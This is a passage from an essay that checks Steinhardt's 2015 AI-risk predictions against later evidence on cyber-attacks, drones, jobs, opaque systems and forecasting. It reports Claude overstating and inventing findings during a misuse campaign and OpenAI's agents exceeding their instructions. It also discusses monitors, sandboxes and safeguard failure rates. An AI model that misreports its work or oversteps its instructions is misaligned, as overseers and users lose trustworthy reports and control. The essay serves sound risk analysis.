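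The 3% figure is the weaker part. Steinhardt's cyber-attack scenario requires cars that attackers can hack remotely, software that can drive them all, preparations that nobody notices, and enough damage to win a decisive military advantage. If each step has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the scenario has a 6% chance. If each has a 25% chance, the scenario has a 0.4% chance, and five risks of that size add up to 2% at most. But any risks that Steinhardt didn't think of can only raise the total.

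The 14% total also isn't a guide to where effort should go, because research on hacked cars would still address a 3% risk. The total is mainly a reason to do work that helps with several risks at once.

None of the catastrophes has happened since 2015, but this is weak evidence against the argument. If the total risk for those years had been 14%, there would still have been an 86% chance that none would happen. Steinhardt was also writing about systems more capable than most that existed in that period.

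### What near-misses show

Steinhardt writes that several "near-misses" may point to an underlying principle. He seems to mean scenarios that are almost plausible enough to worry about individually. Safety engineers use the term for actual events, such as two aircraft passing too close to each other, and AI companies now have many near-misses in that sense.

Suppose a company relies on a monitor, with a sandbox as backup. In one year the monitor fails ten times, and the sandbox prevents a disaster each time. If the sandbox fails once in 1,000 tries, the company can expect a disaster every 100 years. If the sandbox fails once in 20, the company can expect one every two years. Ten successes in a row are likely either way, with a probability of 99% in the first case and 60% in the second. So these near-misses give a fair idea of how often the monitor fails but are almost no help in judging how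 reliable the sandbox is. Managers could disagree about whether the safeguards work or the company has been lucky.

Investigators can learn more about causes from near misses. If they keep finding the same cause, they have something like the principle Steinhardt was looking for, but they can find it only if companies report what happened. *AI Accidents*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends that policymakers help companies share information about accidents and near misses. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) go further and apply hazard analysis, which engineers developed for other large, dangerous systems, to the long-tail risks of AI.

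### Cyber-attacks

Steinhardt is more specific about cyber-attacks than about anything else on his list, so his predictions about them are easier to check. He expected that a small group with AI could attack internet-connected devices such as cars, and that the attack would be hard to detect in advance. He thought it would be very hard to control who gets AI, since it needs no particular raw material. He also suggested that a small team could get more computing power by taking over other people's computers. The largest network of hijacked computers at the time had included 30 million machines.

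Steinhardt was right almost immediately that cars could be hacked. In July 2015 two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, showed that they could take control of a moving Jeep over the internet, and Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The researchers did not use AI, though, and nobody has since used hacked cars as a weapon on the scale he imagined.

The first well-documented cyber-attack carried out mostly by AI was espionage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and supervised. But Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming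 to have passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check everything.

This group was well resourced, so the case doesn't support Steinhardt's claim about small groups. Anthropic's evidence from the following year supports it better. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop (2026), Anthropic concluded that AI had removed the skill advantage that state hackers used to have over lone criminals. The cases include Chinese undergraduates who ran what amounted to a workshop for exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. In a separate study of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity, Anthropic found that the more dangerous users differed from the less dangerous ones in how well they organised the AI's work, and no longer in technical skill. However,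 Anthropic can see only its own users, and it doesn't know how many attackers it missed.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' cyber abilities itself, so its results don't depend on catching attackers. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. The length would grow 2.8 times in a year at the first rate and 5.9 times at the second. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company's network, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. These were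 controlled tests, and a real company may have people watching for intruders.

Steinhardt was partly wrong about control. The most capable models need huge numbers of specialised chips, which are a kind of raw material, and the United States has restricted exports of them to China since 2022. Most attackers reach these models through a company's servers, so the company can see their requests and ban them, as Anthropic did during the ten days it spent mapping the espionage campaign. The attackers did not need to build a network of hijacked computers first, because they could open accounts. But his argument does apply to models that anyone can download, since nobody can ban a user who runs a copy on their own computer.

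Whether AI helps attackers more than defenders is still disputed. Anthropic defends releasing such models partly by arguing that defenders need the same abilities, and its investigators used Claude to analyse the data from the espionage campaign. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues doubted that the two sides would stay closely matched, and recommended research on clearly defensive techniques, such as detecting intruders and repairing insecure code. Finding a flaw with AI helps defenders only if somebody installs the repair before an attacker exploits the flaw, and hospitals and small companies are often slow to install repairs.

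### Cheap weapons

Steinhardt expected small drones to give governments and terrorists cheap weapons that would be hard to detect or defend against. This has largely come true in one respect, as both armies in the war in Ukraine have used huge numbers of small drones, many costing a few hundred dollars.

He also expected them to be autonomous, but the record on this is less clear. People still steer most of these drones, usually by radio. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reports that software that takes over navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20% to about 70–80%. One reason is that jamming the radio link no longer stops the drone. She describes this as partial autonomy, with people still making the main decisions. In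 2021 a United Nations panel reported that a drone capable of attacking without a link to its operator had been used in Libya, but the panel didn't establish whether the drone had chosen its own targets.

The war has killed and wounded a very large number of people, but it would have been terrible without AI, and it's hard to say how much of the harm autonomy in weapons has caused. Steinhardt also worried that such weapons might malfunction on a large scale, but there is no clear example of this yet.

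AI safety researchers have mostly left this subject to diplomats and lawyers, who have discussed limits on such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. Because of language models, AI companies have to deal with part of it again. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped people who were using Claude to work on software for conventional weapons.

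### Unemployment

Steinhardt was wrong to write that automation was already decreasing the number of jobs available. American employers had about 142 million people on their payrolls in June 2015 and about 159 million ten years later.

Steinhardt's main claim is conditional, so it is harder to test. He thought that if AI automated many jobs quickly, unemployment might jump before governments could respond. Speed matters because employers can cut jobs gradually by not replacing people who retire. Suppose 2% of workers retire each year and AI removes 10% of jobs. Over 20 years that is 0.5% of jobs a year, which retirements would cover. Over two years it is 5% a year, so employers would also have to dismiss people.

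If employers manage automation by not hiring, it will affect young people first. This fits an August 2026 paper by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*. It found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. A comparable figure in the study's first version, a year earlier, was 13%. In September 2026, Wu found no spike in unemployment.

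These results are compatible. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 workers would normally be young people in the most exposed jobs. A 19% shortfall is about four jobs, so it would raise the unemployment rate by at most 0.4 percentage points, and by less if some of those people found other work. The 19% is also relative to their peers' employment, so if that had grown by 10%, employment in the exposed group would have fallen by 11%. Other causes may also have contributed, since many of the software companies that adopted AI early had hired unusually many people during the pandemic.

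The spike in unemployment that Steinhardt described has not happened, but a possible precursor has. To tell whether the spike will happen, economists would have to forecast how fast companies adopt AI, which they can't do from past employment data alone.

### Systems that nobody understands

Steinhardt's example of an opaque system going wrong is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. Automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off American shares within minutes, though they soon recovered most of the loss.

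American regulators took almost five months to publish an explanation. A fund had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. Other programs bought some of these contracts and quickly traded them back and forth. This raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. Prices began to recover after an automatic rule stopped trading in the futures for five seconds.

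The selling program's rule was simple enough to state in one sentence, but nobody understood how the program would interact with thousands of others. Better ways to inspect any single program wouldn't have helped much. The explanation of the crash was still changing in April 2015, two months before the essay, when prosecutors charged a British trader whose fake orders they said had contributed to it.

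Steinhardt feared that opaque systems could eventually cost people control of governments and economies. The Dutch tax authority's search for childcare benefit fraud is a small version of this. A model learned to score applications for risk, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International reported that these officials received no information about why an application had scored highly. The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents, many of whom had to repay large sums, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

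The officials could have rejected the model's suggestions at any time, but they weren't given reasons to weigh, and strict rules made small mistakes look like fraud. People still had the power to intervene but had stopped using it, which can happen with a much simpler model than the ones Steinhardt had in mind. The harm was national, but there is no example yet of a country losing control of its government or economy to software.

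### Assessing risks as regular work

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" covers almost none of the strategic assessment that Steinhardt had asked for. Two of the paper's co-authors, Steinhardt and Amodei, soon returned to part of that assessment in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by 26 authors on how criminals, terrorists and states might use AI.

Misuse returned to the technical agenda in 2021, when Hendrycks and colleagues put the detection of malicious use under monitoring. Their fourth heading, "external safety" ("systemic safety" in another version of the paper), covers dangers in a system's surroundings. Its two parts are machine learning for cyber defence and machine learning that helps leaders make better decisions, for example by forecasting events and pointing out considerations that people have missed. They compare AI with nuclear weapons, which were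 technically reliable but became especially unsafe during the Cold War because of misunderstandings and political turmoil.

Steinhardt tried forecasting himself. In August 2021 he commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on several standard tests, and he compared them with the results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022):

| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Best result by then |
|---|---|---|
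| Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising pictures that someone has altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters underestimated progress in capabilities and overestimated progress in robustness. One year of results on a few tests is weak evidence, but the errors fit Steinhardt's 2015 complaint that the field was working much harder on extending capabilities than on fixing fragile models.

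He also worked on the kind of program that the 2021 list had proposed. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), Danny Halawi, Fred Zhang, Chen Yueh-Han and Steinhardt built a system that searches the news and estimates the probability of an event. They scored each forecast by its squared error, so lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. The system averaged 0.179, against 0.149 for the combined forecasts of people on forecasting websites. A program like this can estimate the chance of a risk that someone has already described, but it is less clear how it would find a new one.

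Governments now do much of this work. Britain set up AISI in 2023, and in its first two years it studied more than 30 leading AI systems, including their abilities in cyber-attacks, chemistry and biology. The government says it wants to understand these systems as they develop (*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired with advisers nominated by about 30 countries, reviews the evidence on three kinds of risk: malicious use, malfunctions, and effects on society such as lost jobs. It covers general-purpose AI, so it mostly leaves out the programs that steer drones.

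By the standard used for the other problems, strategic assessment is a research program. It has also found risks that the essay omits. Anthropic's 2026 report on misuse covers seven areas, only two of which, cyber operations and weapons, are on Steinhardt's list. He mentions synthetic biology, but only as an example of a technology that is easier to control than AI.

### One list or two

Limiting the list to accidents has some advantages. Developers can prevent some accidents by improving the objective or the training data, while misuse also calls for banning accounts, passing laws and catching criminals. The two also have to be measured differently. If a safeguard stops 99% of harmful requests, a careless user who tries once has a 1% chance of getting through, but a determined attacker who tries 300 different requests has about a 95% chance of getting at least one through, if the attempts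 are independent. Researchers who measure ordinary failure rates would therefore badly underestimate misuse. The post *AI safety strategies landscape* treats alignment as only one kind of safety strategy, and suggests that people already have a fairly good idea of what to do about misuse and risks to society.

The boundary between misuse and accidents was also clearer in 2016. Amodei and colleagues pictured a criminal who trains his own "smart hacker", a system that does what its designer wants. The spies in 2025 used a model whose designer, Anthropic, had tried to prevent such use. They misused the model, but it also did harm that Anthropic hadn't intended, which is close to the 2016 definition of an accident. Models that get better at finding software flaws become more useful to criminals and also more dangerous when they go beyond their instructions, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

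Listing accidents and misuse separately makes sense for choosing research methods, but it is a poor way to decide whether a model is safe to release, because fixing one problem can make the other worse. If a company trains its model to follow users' instructions more exactly, the model will be less likely to attack a system its user told it to leave alone, but more likely to attack one a criminal told it to break into. A team that tested only for accidents would record an improvement and miss the increased risk of misuse.
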